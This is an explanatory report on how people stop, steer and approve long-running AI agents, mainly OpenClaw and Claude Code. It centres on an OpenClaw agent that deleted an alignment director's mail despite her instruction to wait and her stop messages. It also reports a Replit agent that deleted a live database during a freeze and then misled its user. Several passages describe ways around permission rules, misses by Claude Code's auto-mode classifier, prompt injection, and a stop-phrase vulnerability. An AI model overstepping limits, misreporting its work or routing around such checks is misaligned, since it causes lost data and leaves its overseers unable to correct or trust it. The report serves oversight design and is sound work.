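# Human control of long-running AI agents: stopping, correcting and deciding in advance

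## How an agent run works and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly using tools. A language model alone produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it open files, run commands, search the web or delete an email, and returns the result of each action before the model chooses the next one. A run is everything an agent, or a group of agents, does from the start of a task until the task ends or someone stops it.

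People can control a run by writing rules before it starts, approving or refusing actions along the way, sending corrections, halting it and making repairs afterwards. Some systems allow all of these. Others take no human input once started, so people must write down every choice beforehand or leave it to the models. This difference matters more as runs get longer, because the person who started the agent may be asleep for much of the run, whereas a chatbot user reads each answer before asking for the next.

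Two runs from 2026 give an idea of the present scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August. It is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check. The researcher Tianyi Peng sent occasional high-level instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to the company's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Several entries show agents working between two and four in the morning.

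*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 agents and no steering from a researcher. The agents worked for 28.7 hours on instructions that people had finished writing before the start. The comparison with the earlier run is imperfect, because the later team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

### The loop

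Suppose a person asks an agent to sort a mailbox of 3,000 messages by archiving the newsletters, deleting the junk and leaving anything from a friend or colleague. The steps below follow Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which covers the company's coding agent Claude Code and other agents that developers build on the same software.

1. The software sends the model its context: the user's request, any standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far.
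2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is one action the model requests. Here it requests a list of the 50 oldest messages.
3. The software checks whether the call may go ahead and then executes it. The model itself never touches the mailbox.
4. The software adds the result, 50 senders and subject lines, to the context and calls the model again.
5. The model requests the deletion of twelve messages, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model gives a reply with no tool call in it, such as a summary of what it archived and deleted.

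The model boundary is the moment after the tool calls finish and before the next call to the model. A message that the user types while a tool is running has to wait until then, because the model reads nothing between one call to it and the next.

Anthropic's *Glossary* defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the end of the model's response, including any number of tool calls, so sorting the whole mailbox could be a single turn. Anthropic's page on the loop instead uses "turn" for one round trip from model to tools and back, and the software's "max turns" setting counts those round trips. Setting it to 30 allows 30 rounds of tool use, which may not get an agent far through 3,000 messages.

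Every message the agent opens adds to its context, and the model can take in only a limited amount at once, called the context window. When the context approaches this limit, Claude Code compacts it by clearing older tool outputs and then replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. An instruction the user gave only in the conversation can disappear at this point, as one did before an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's mail. A rule in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, survives because Claude Code reloads that file from disk after compaction.

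An agent can also hand parts of the task to subagents, for example one per mail folder. A subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation and returns only its final response to the agent that started it. A user who told the main agent to leave mail from the tax office alone cannot assume that the subagent has that instruction.

### Requests and enforced commands

A user who wants no mail deleted can write "do not delete anything" in the prompt or forbid the delete tool in the settings. The model reads the prompt as a request, along with the rest of its context, and may well comply, but nothing in the software prevents a deletion if it does not. If the user forbids the tool in the settings, the software checks each tool call and blocks any that would use it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where prompts and CLAUDE.md influence what the model attempts and permission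 rules determine what the software allows.

A rule that forbids an entire tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. For each blocked call, the model receives a rejection instead of a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

An agent can get around a rule by doing the same thing another way. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so a rule against "git push", which uploads code, does not block "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. In the mailbox, an agent banned from using the delete tool could still delete messages with a short script if it had a command line and the mail password. Users should therefore restrict what the agent can reach, such as its network access and passwords,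 as well as the tool they expect it to use.

Stopping has the same two forms. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, sending the agent a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the work has stopped. The stop command uses a separate cancellation path, which reports the actual outcome.

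### What a person can do, and when

| Control | In the mailbox | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules beforehand | Forbid deletion; cap the cost | The software enforces settings; wishes in the prompt are requests |
| Approving an action | See "delete 12 messages" and answer yes or no | The software holds the call until the answer comes |
| Answering the agent's question | "Is mail from your old landlord junk?" | The model reads the answer and decides what to do with it |
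| Steering | Type "keep anything with an invoice" | The model reads it at the next model boundary |
| Pausing | Halt at noon, continue in the evening | The software halts the work and keeps finished results |
| Stopping | End the run | The software cancels the work, whatever the model's output |
| Taking over | Sort the last folder by hand | The person acts directly |
| Undoing afterwards | Restore deleted messages | Depends on what the mail service has kept |

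Before a run starts, a person can limit its number of round trips and its cost. Claude Code's software for developers sets neither limit by default. A cost limit also includes the cost of subagents.

Users can correct the agent when they answer an approval prompt. If the user refuses the twelve deletions and adds the comment "the third is from my sister", Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the work continues. If the user refuses a prompt from the main conversation without adding a comment, the turn ends. Users can also add or remove permission rules while the agent is working, and the change applies from the next tool call.

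Steering can take effect later than the user expects. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model reads a correction once the current tool calls finish, and adjusts before its next step. How much happens in the meantime depends on how the software runs those calls. Suppose the model has requested twenty deletions in OpenClaw. If OpenClaw runs them one at a time and the user objects during the third, it finishes that one and skips the remaining seventeen. If it launched them in parallel, all twenty go ahead. If the model put all twenty into one command, ordinary steering lets that command finish. OpenClaw's control panel also has a "Send now" link, which interrupts some kinds of running tools so that the correction arrives sooner.

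Operators can stop some agents but have no way to correct them as they run. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, an operator can redirect an agent only if the developer has added code for this to the agent's loop. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, the code must collect waiting messages before each call to the model and mark the model's response and the tool calls as interruptible. Without these additions, the operator can watch the agent, cancel a tool call or cancel the whole test, but cannot send the agent a message.

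When Inspect's remote connection is switched on, a question from an agent holds up that agent's work until someone connects with a program that can display it. If the agent asks about the landlord at eleven at night and the user doesn't look until breakfast, work on the mailbox is held up overnight.

A person who has taken over for a while may want to hand the work back to the agent. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk. The agent may get no such note about changes to a mailbox on a remote server, in which case the user should tell it what they moved so that it doesn't continue from an outdated list.

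### What a working stop needs

A stop works only if someone notices the problem, a channel delivers the command at once, the command reaches everything the run has started, and the system can be recovered afterwards.

A person can notice a problem most easily when the agent asks for something. If the operator has switched notifications on, Inspect can send an alert by text message, email or Slack when an agent asks a question or needs an approval. An agent that deletes the wrong mail under a rule allowing deletion has no reason to ask, so neither alert goes out, and the user has to look to find out unless developers have set up another alert. They can give the agent a tool for raising alerts itself, or write code that raises one under a set condition, but someone has to think of that condition in advance.

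In Claude Code, the fast channel is the Escape key, which cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for the next instruction. A typed "stop" goes through the steering queue instead. However, if messages were already waiting when the user pressed Escape, Claude Code sends them next, and the agent may start work again on those.

It is harder to stop everything once an agent has started other agents or programs. Claude Code has a separate key command that kills all background subagents in a session, and the user must press it twice within three seconds to confirm. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a stopped workflow (a script that runs many subagents) stays on the screen while any of its agents' processes are still running, and a second stop signals them again. In OpenClaw, interrupting a tool that is only checking on a background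 command ends the check, but the command keeps running. The subagent in the newsletters folder may therefore still be deleting after the main agent goes quiet.

Recovery depends on where the agent acted. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These copies don't cover files changed by shell commands or actions on remote systems, such as databases or the mailbox. Claude Code's record of the session lists every tool call and result, which helps the user find out which messages the agent deleted, but whether they can be recovered depends on the mail service. If the service deletes messages permanently, stopping the agent afterwards won't bring them back, so the user needed to require approval before the deletion.

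### Branching on data and branching on a person's answer

A preset rule is a decision, written before the run starts, about what to do if a given condition arises. For example, a user might write, "If the sender is in the address book, keep the message; if it is a newsletter more than a year old, archive it." What the system does then depends on facts it finds during the run. The user doesn't need to know those facts in advance, only which facts will matter and what the system should do in response.

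Now suppose the agent finds 400 messages from a former employer that the user had forgotten about. Whether to keep them depends on a pay dispute that isn't recorded in the mailbox. If the user is available, they can look at the folder and say "keep those until March". If the system can wait for this answer and act on it, its next step can depend on what a person says during the run as well as on data. A rule written that morning could not have included this answer, because the user had not yet considered the question.

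Preset rules can handle the unexpected in other ways. "When in doubt, keep" prevents the worst outcome but leaves the mailbox full of junk. "Do what the user would want" leaves the decision to the model, which may guess well but has no record of the dispute. "Ask me about any folder with more than 100 messages" creates a sign-off point, a planned place where work waits for a person's decision. This rule gets the user's actual answer, but only if the software can ask someone and wait for a reply.

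Some software doesn't let an agent consult the user during a run. One Claude Code permission mode for unattended agents never prompts the user. It runs the tools the user approved beforehand and denies everything else, and it also denies the tool for asking the user questions. Workflow scripts take no user input while they run. If a user wants to sign off between stages, Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow.

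The two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrate this distinction. In August, Peng could decide partway through what the agents should work on next. In November, the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, and no researcher changed the plan. The task suited that arrangement because Lean could check each proof without human help, whereas no program can check in the same way whether the user will miss a deleted email.

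## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting email until she got to the computer it was running on. Her X post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

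The agent lost the instruction to wait, and the software then failed to treat her messages as a command to stop. If either safeguard had worked, she would have lost little or no mail.

### The evening of the deletion

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it through a chat app. For weeks it had worked well on a small test inbox, which she called her toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in other accounts when she pointed it at her real inbox as well. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to".

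The real inbox was much larger. Its contents filled the model's context, and OpenClaw compacted the conversation. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction at this point.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Yue's posts on his blog and described the screenshot she had published, which shows the agent running a series of shell commands with comments written by the model. One comment describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Another reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands.

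Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb". She killed all the processes on the machine, which ended the run.

Yue posted on February 23, and the public record of the incident uses that date. The deletion probably happened the evening before, because Willison had already quoted her post by 1:01 p.m. on the 23rd.

### How much the agent deleted

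Reports differ widely on how many emails the agent deleted. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who told an audience at Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished, while TechBriefly (2026) puts the number at 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the most cautious wording, stating that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

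The only first-hand figure for how many emails were affected comes from the agent. When Yue confronted it afterwards, it replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That figure includes archived messages, which stay in the mailbox, and the agent may not have actually counted the emails. Yue's widely quoted posts give no number.

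It is therefore safe to say that the agent trashed and archived mail without approval, probably hundreds of messages. This was probably not the "entire inbox", because the visible commands targeted older mail and excluded a keep list. Some or all of the loss may also have been temporary, since the account was on Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

### An instruction that existed only in the conversation

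Yue had given her rule in the chat, so it was part of the text that compaction shortens. If her explanation is right, the summary kept the instruction to clear out old mail but left out the rule limiting it.

Yue was not certain that this was the full explanation. When another user on X suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She added that she might have missed something, saying "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

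The agent's own explanation doesn't show whether compaction had removed the rule. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the rule, so the model could have agreed with her even if no trace of the original was left in its context.

The agent then recorded a new rule in its memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. Tom's Hardware points out that text in this file survives compaction. This makes the rule more durable, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

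OpenClaw already had a check that the software enforces. The release notes for the version after the incident mention a mode that asks the user about any shell command not on an approved list. Such a list can allow too much when one program does several jobs. The agent searched the inbox with a command-line mail program called gog, and apparently used the same program to trash messages. If Yue had approved gog by name so that the agent could read her mail, she would probably have approved the deletions too. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have allowed the searches and blocked the deletions.

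Another restriction given only in words had failed in July 2025, with more damage. The software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, which hosts and runs its users' programs, in what Windows Central describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his company's live database and then misled him about what it had done. It had kept its access to the database during the freeze, so the freeze worked only if the model obeyed it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that protecting live data no longer depended on the model's compliance.

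### Why her messages did not count as a stop

OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If the message matches, the software itself cancels the run. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the earlier list, which had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The command "/stop" also worked.

The software removed spaces around the message, put it in lower case and checked whether the whole message was identical to an entry on its list of stop phrases. "Stop" on its own would have ended the run. "STOP OPENCLAW" became "stop openclaw", which was not on the list, so the software handled it like any other message.

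| Yue's message | List that evening | First version of the fix | Released fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match | No match |
| "Do not do that" | No match | No match | Stops the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the run | Stops the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the run | Stops the run |

Several people told Yue that "stop" on its own would have worked. PC Gamer (2026) found it strange that she had not tried it and suggested the incident might not be real. But people in a hurry often write a name or a short sentence, and she could not have known from the chat that "STOP OPENCLAW" was less effective than "stop".

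OpenClaw's developers changed the list within about two days. The code change does not include Yue's name, but it adds her last two messages almost word for word and uses "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as its example, so the connection is fairly clear. The new list has 20 phrases, including "please stop" and "stop the agent", and the new code ignores punctuation at the end of a message. Before the change, even "Stop!" would apparently have failed because of the exclamation mark.

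At first the developers deliberately chose not to treat "do not do that" as a stop command, and their code change includes a test that fails if the software accepts the phrase as one. Version 2026.2.24 accepts it and adds stop words in nine other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's update feed lists the release time as 02:59 UTC on February 25.

The developers kept the requirement that the whole message match. This is sensible because a user who writes "stop the weekly newsletter" is giving the agent a task, and software that reacted to "stop" anywhere in a message would end the run instead. But some obvious stop messages still fail. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has no entry for "stop deleting my emails". The developers have also added "halt" and removed "wait", so if a user who learned the earlier list sends "wait", OpenClaw now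 treats it as an ordinary message.

A stop button avoids the matching problem. OpenClaw's browser control panel had one at the time, and it called the same cancellation function, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

Even a recognised stop may leave programs running in the background. It cancels the current run, clears the messages waiting in that session and stops any subagents the run has started, and the reply gives the number of subagents stopped. Background programs that the agent has started need a separate kill command. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to run that command, so this part of the stop depends on the model following an instruction. A user who has just watched the agent ignore one may not want to rely on that. If the deletion loop was running in the background, "stop" might have ended the agent's run and left the loop going. Killing every process on the Mac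 mini stopped both the run and any background loop.

### Where the messages probably went

A message that is not a stop phrase goes into a queue, and the queue mode determines when the model reads it. In the present default mode, steer, the model reads it at the next model boundary. With this setting, "Do not do that" would have reached the model as soon as the command then running finished.

The default queue mode was probably different in February. Openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, includes a copy of the queue documentation from January 2026. The documentation lists collect, which holds new messages until the current run ends, as the default for every chat channel. OpenClaw switched the default to steer on April 29, according to Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), third-party release notes.

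If Yue had not changed the setting, the model probably saw none of her four messages while it was deleting her mail. The software would have delivered them only after the agent finished, and the agent planned to continue until it had deleted all the old mail.

This explanation is an inference from the default settings, and no OpenClaw maintainer has confirmed it. It fits the screenshot, in which the agent keeps issuing commands and never answers Yue's question about what it is doing. But Yue may have changed the queue mode, and the screenshot could have looked similar if the model had read her messages and ignored them. A faster queue would help only if the messages reached the model late.

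### One correction under four queue modes

Suppose that at 6:00 an agent starts a four-minute command that trashes 500 old messages. If nobody intervenes, the agent will then trash a second batch and finish the run at 6:10. The user writes "keep anything from the school" at 6:01 and "and the invoices" at 6:02. Neither is a stop phrase. The table shows how the rules in OpenClaw's *Command queue* apply to this case.

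| Queue mode | First batch | Second batch | When the model reads the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Runs until 6:04 | The model can change or cancel its plan | Both at 6:04 |
| Followup | Runs until 6:04 | Goes ahead as planned | The first at 6:10, the second once the agent has dealt with the first |
| Collect | Runs until 6:04 | Goes ahead as planned | Both together at 6:10 |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts it at 6:01 | Happens only if the model requests it again | The first at 6:01, the second at 6:02 after another abort |

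Steer mode protects the second batch if the model follows the correction, but not the first, because steering does not abort a tool that is already running. If the command runs at a steady pace, it has trashed about 125 messages by 6:01 and trashes another 375 after the user objects. Interrupt mode saves most of those 375, but the first 125 are in the trash under every mode.

In followup and collect modes, the agent receives a correction only after finishing the work that needed correcting. These modes suit messages that add a new task, such as "when you're done, do the same for my work account". Collect combines waiting messages into a single new turn so that the user doesn't get separate replies, but on Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw still runs them one at a time.

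Interrupt mode would have stopped the deletion of Yue's mail at 6:00, when she asked what was going on. It was available in January, although the documentation then labelled it a legacy option. Its drawback is that any message ends the current run, even "how far have you got?", so an agent in the middle of a long job has to start a new run each time somebody asks. Users can change the mode for a single session, so they could choose interrupt for deleting mail and steer for research.

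Even under steer, some runs cannot accept new messages partway through, so OpenClaw holds the message until the run ends, as it would under followup. A user who knows only that steer is the default may expect a correction to arrive minutes or hours before it does.

The queue also has a size limit, by default 20 messages per session. When it is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages and keeps a short summary of them for the model. An operator can instead set it to reject new messages, so a user with 20 corrections already waiting cannot add another.

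Stop phrases and "/stop" bypass this queue and clear it. OpenClaw cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the current run, because the end of that run could otherwise release a waiting message and start the agent working again. According to OpenClaw's description, sending "stop" once should be enough, although one person who replied to Yue on X advised sending it several times if several tasks were queued.

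### Who is allowed to stop the agent

For a time, anyone who could message an OpenClaw agent could stop it. OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that OpenClaw acted on stop phrases without checking whether the sender had permission to give the agent commands. An outsider could use this flaw to disrupt an agent's work without an account, even if the owner had made no mistake. A related gap let outsiders see information about the agent's models and logins. The entry rates the severity at 6.9 out of 10.

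The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.26, and version 2026.3.1 added the missing check. The flaw existed before the fix that followed Yue's incident, but that fix's longer list of stop phrases made it easier to trigger. In a group chat, a person who wrote "please stop" to a friend could conceivably have halted someone else's agent.

The check also has a drawback, because other people may notice a problem before the owner does. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and the agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts. Each recipient could see the problem on their own phone, but with the check in place, they could not stop the agent by replying "stop" and would have to reach its owner another way.

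How strict the check should be depends on how much harm an unwanted stop can do. The owner loses a few minutes if a stranger halts an inbox clean-up, but halting an agent that is moving a company's records between databases may leave the records split between the two. An attacker might also want to switch off an agent that watches for intrusions. Where an interruption does little harm, it seems reasonable to let many people pause an agent but only the owner restart it. Outsiders could still pause the agent to be a nuisance, so this arrangement would suit a family's or small team's agent better than one that answers the public.

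The same difficulty arises among legitimate users who share a session. When one of them asks OpenClaw to stop, it checks each waiting message and active run and cancels only those that person is allowed to cancel. This prevents one colleague from cancelling another's requests, but it also means that a person who sees the agent doing damage may be unable to stop it if somebody else started the run.

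### Inspect: stopping with a key

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has separate controls for stopping and correcting an agent. If the operator types a message, the agent receives it before its next call to the model, much as in OpenClaw's steer mode. To act sooner, the operator presses Escape, which interrupts the model's response or the running tool call. The agent continues after the operator types a message. Because stopping has its own key, the software does not have to work out from the wording whether "do not do that" is an order to halt or a comment.

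Another key cancels only the running tool call, which is useful when a command is stuck but the plan is sound. There is also a key that ends the agent's attempt at the test, and the operator then chooses whether to score the unfinished work or record an error. Inspect's two ready-made agents support all of this without extra code.

When the operator interrupts a tool call, Inspect adds a result to the conversation that marks the call as cancelled. Without that result, the conversation would show the model's request but no outcome, and the model might continue as if the action had succeeded. The result doesn't show how far the command got, so an agent that had been trashing 500 messages would have to check the mailbox to find out how many were gone.

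Inspect has no authentication of its own for these controls, and UK AISI warns that anyone who can reach its network port can direct the agent. The recommended setup accepts connections only from the same machine, so an operator elsewhere first logs in to that machine over SSH, a standard encrypted connection. If the operator logs in before an emergency, the identity check is already done and a single keypress interrupts the agent. This works well for a researcher at a desk with the program open. It would have been less help to Yue, who had only her phone, unless she had set up the connection beforehand.

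Inspect also records each intervention in the test log. It labels the operator's messages to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation, and it makes separate entries for interruptions with Escape and for attempts that the operator ended. Researchers can then tell from the log whether the agent changed course by itself or because someone told it to. This matters in tests of what a model can do unaided, because an intervention can invalidate the result.

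OpenClaw also saves session transcripts in files the user can open. Yue's transcripts should show whether compaction removed her instruction and whether any of her four messages reached the model before she got to the Mac mini.

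## Claude Code: approving each action or interrupting when needed

Claude Code lets users refuse an action at an approval prompt before it happens, or interrupt work that has already begun. The session's permission mode determines how often Claude Code asks for approval. Until August 2026, new sessions asked before most actions by default. Anthropic has since changed the default to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

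### Permission modes

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of the code, and old ones collect on both the user's computer and the team's server. The agent lists the branches on the server and tries to run a command that deletes those matching a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The table applies the rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes* to this command.

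| Mode | What it does | The command to delete branches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access | Waits for the user's answer |
| Accept edits | Lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking | Waits for the user's answer |
| Plan | Blocks edits until the user approves a written plan | Should appear in the plan first |
| Auto | Sends riskier actions to a classifier | The classifier should block it |
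| Don't ask | Denies anything that would need a prompt | Fails unless a rule allows it |
| Bypass permissions | Skips nearly all checks | Runs at once |

Accept edits mode lets the agent move and delete files inside the project folder as well as edit them. Users can change modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which turns off most prompts.

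In plan mode, the user judges the whole approach before the agent changes any code. They can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. While the plan is waiting for approval, pressing Shift+Tab approves it, so a user who wants to leave plan mode without approving it must press Escape first.

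While the agent is working, the user can press Escape to interrupt it or type a correction. If the agent asks a question, the user can choose a listed answer, type their own, or cancel the question, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

A prompt normally pauses the work until someone answers. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code makes an exception for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. The terminal shows a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues working.

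### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's own rules, but ignores very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. It then allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

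According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, because these could persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain a prompt injection, text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results before they reach the agent.

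The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action at more length. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
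| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It comes from an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the current default is Sonnet 5.

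In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history on the server. The request to clean up old branches is similarly vague, and the deletion can't be undone, so Anthropic gives this as a case that auto mode should block.

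Users can also set limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads of code until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and compaction can remove it. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction to wait. Compaction doesn't affect a deny rule in the settings.

### The February 2026 study

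On February 18, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, its largest study of how people supervise agents. One part covers interactive Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other covers 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. The researchers could not link those calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they also could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

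The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

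In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample, some of which may have been tests. The 0.8% figure describes agents built by Anthropic's customers, not Claude Code.

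Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
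| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

### Whether experienced users monitor more closely

Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervise the agent, approving fewer individual actions but watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this conclusion, but it could have several other causes.

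Switching to automatic approval may itself increase interruptions. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt. With automatic approval there is no prompt, so the user has to interrupt instead. Researchers would have to count refusals and interruptions together to find out whether people object more often overall.

Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because longer turns give users more time to interrupt. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last two. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts 5 times per 100 minutes and the experienced user 4.5 times.

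Experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent this heavily may have trusted it more, or known more about programming, from their first session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew the subject better. That knowledge need not have come from using Claude Code.

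Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. An agent may also make more mistakes when nobody checks each step. A user who notices the same proportion of mistakes as before would then interrupt more often, and the interruption rate would not include the mistakes nobody noticed.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support the idea that they actively monitor the agent. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. Another 36% fell into the other four categories in the table, some of which, such as changing the requirements, have little to do with catching an error.

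The number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session from August to December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as good news and the rise among customers as a sign of continued supervision. Both interpretations may be right, but the count alone can't establish either.

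*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. In those sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users objected far more often after the agent had finished, correcting it or complaining after about 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterwards works for code that the user can still change, but it is too late if the agent has deleted a database.

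Baumann and colleagues also found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call before the interruption was the one that presents a finished plan, although this tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls. Those users were responding to a plan the software had shown them, and they may not have been watching before it appeared. If Anthropic counted such cases as interruptions, plan mode may also account for some of what looks like monitoring in its figures.

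In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which supports Anthropic's account. But developers who gave agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and the survey found no sign that they made up for this with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, and they don't show how closely people watched between prompts.

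*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with live monitoring. That seems likely for a 45-minute turn, and keeping up gets harder if the user is running several agents. The evidence supports the claim that experienced users keep intervening after they stop approving each action. It doesn't show that they intervene in time, because the February study did not measure whether interruptions came before or after any damage. The study also covers only one vendor and relies mainly on one product, used for software, where people can test the results more easily than in most other work.

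### When the agent asks

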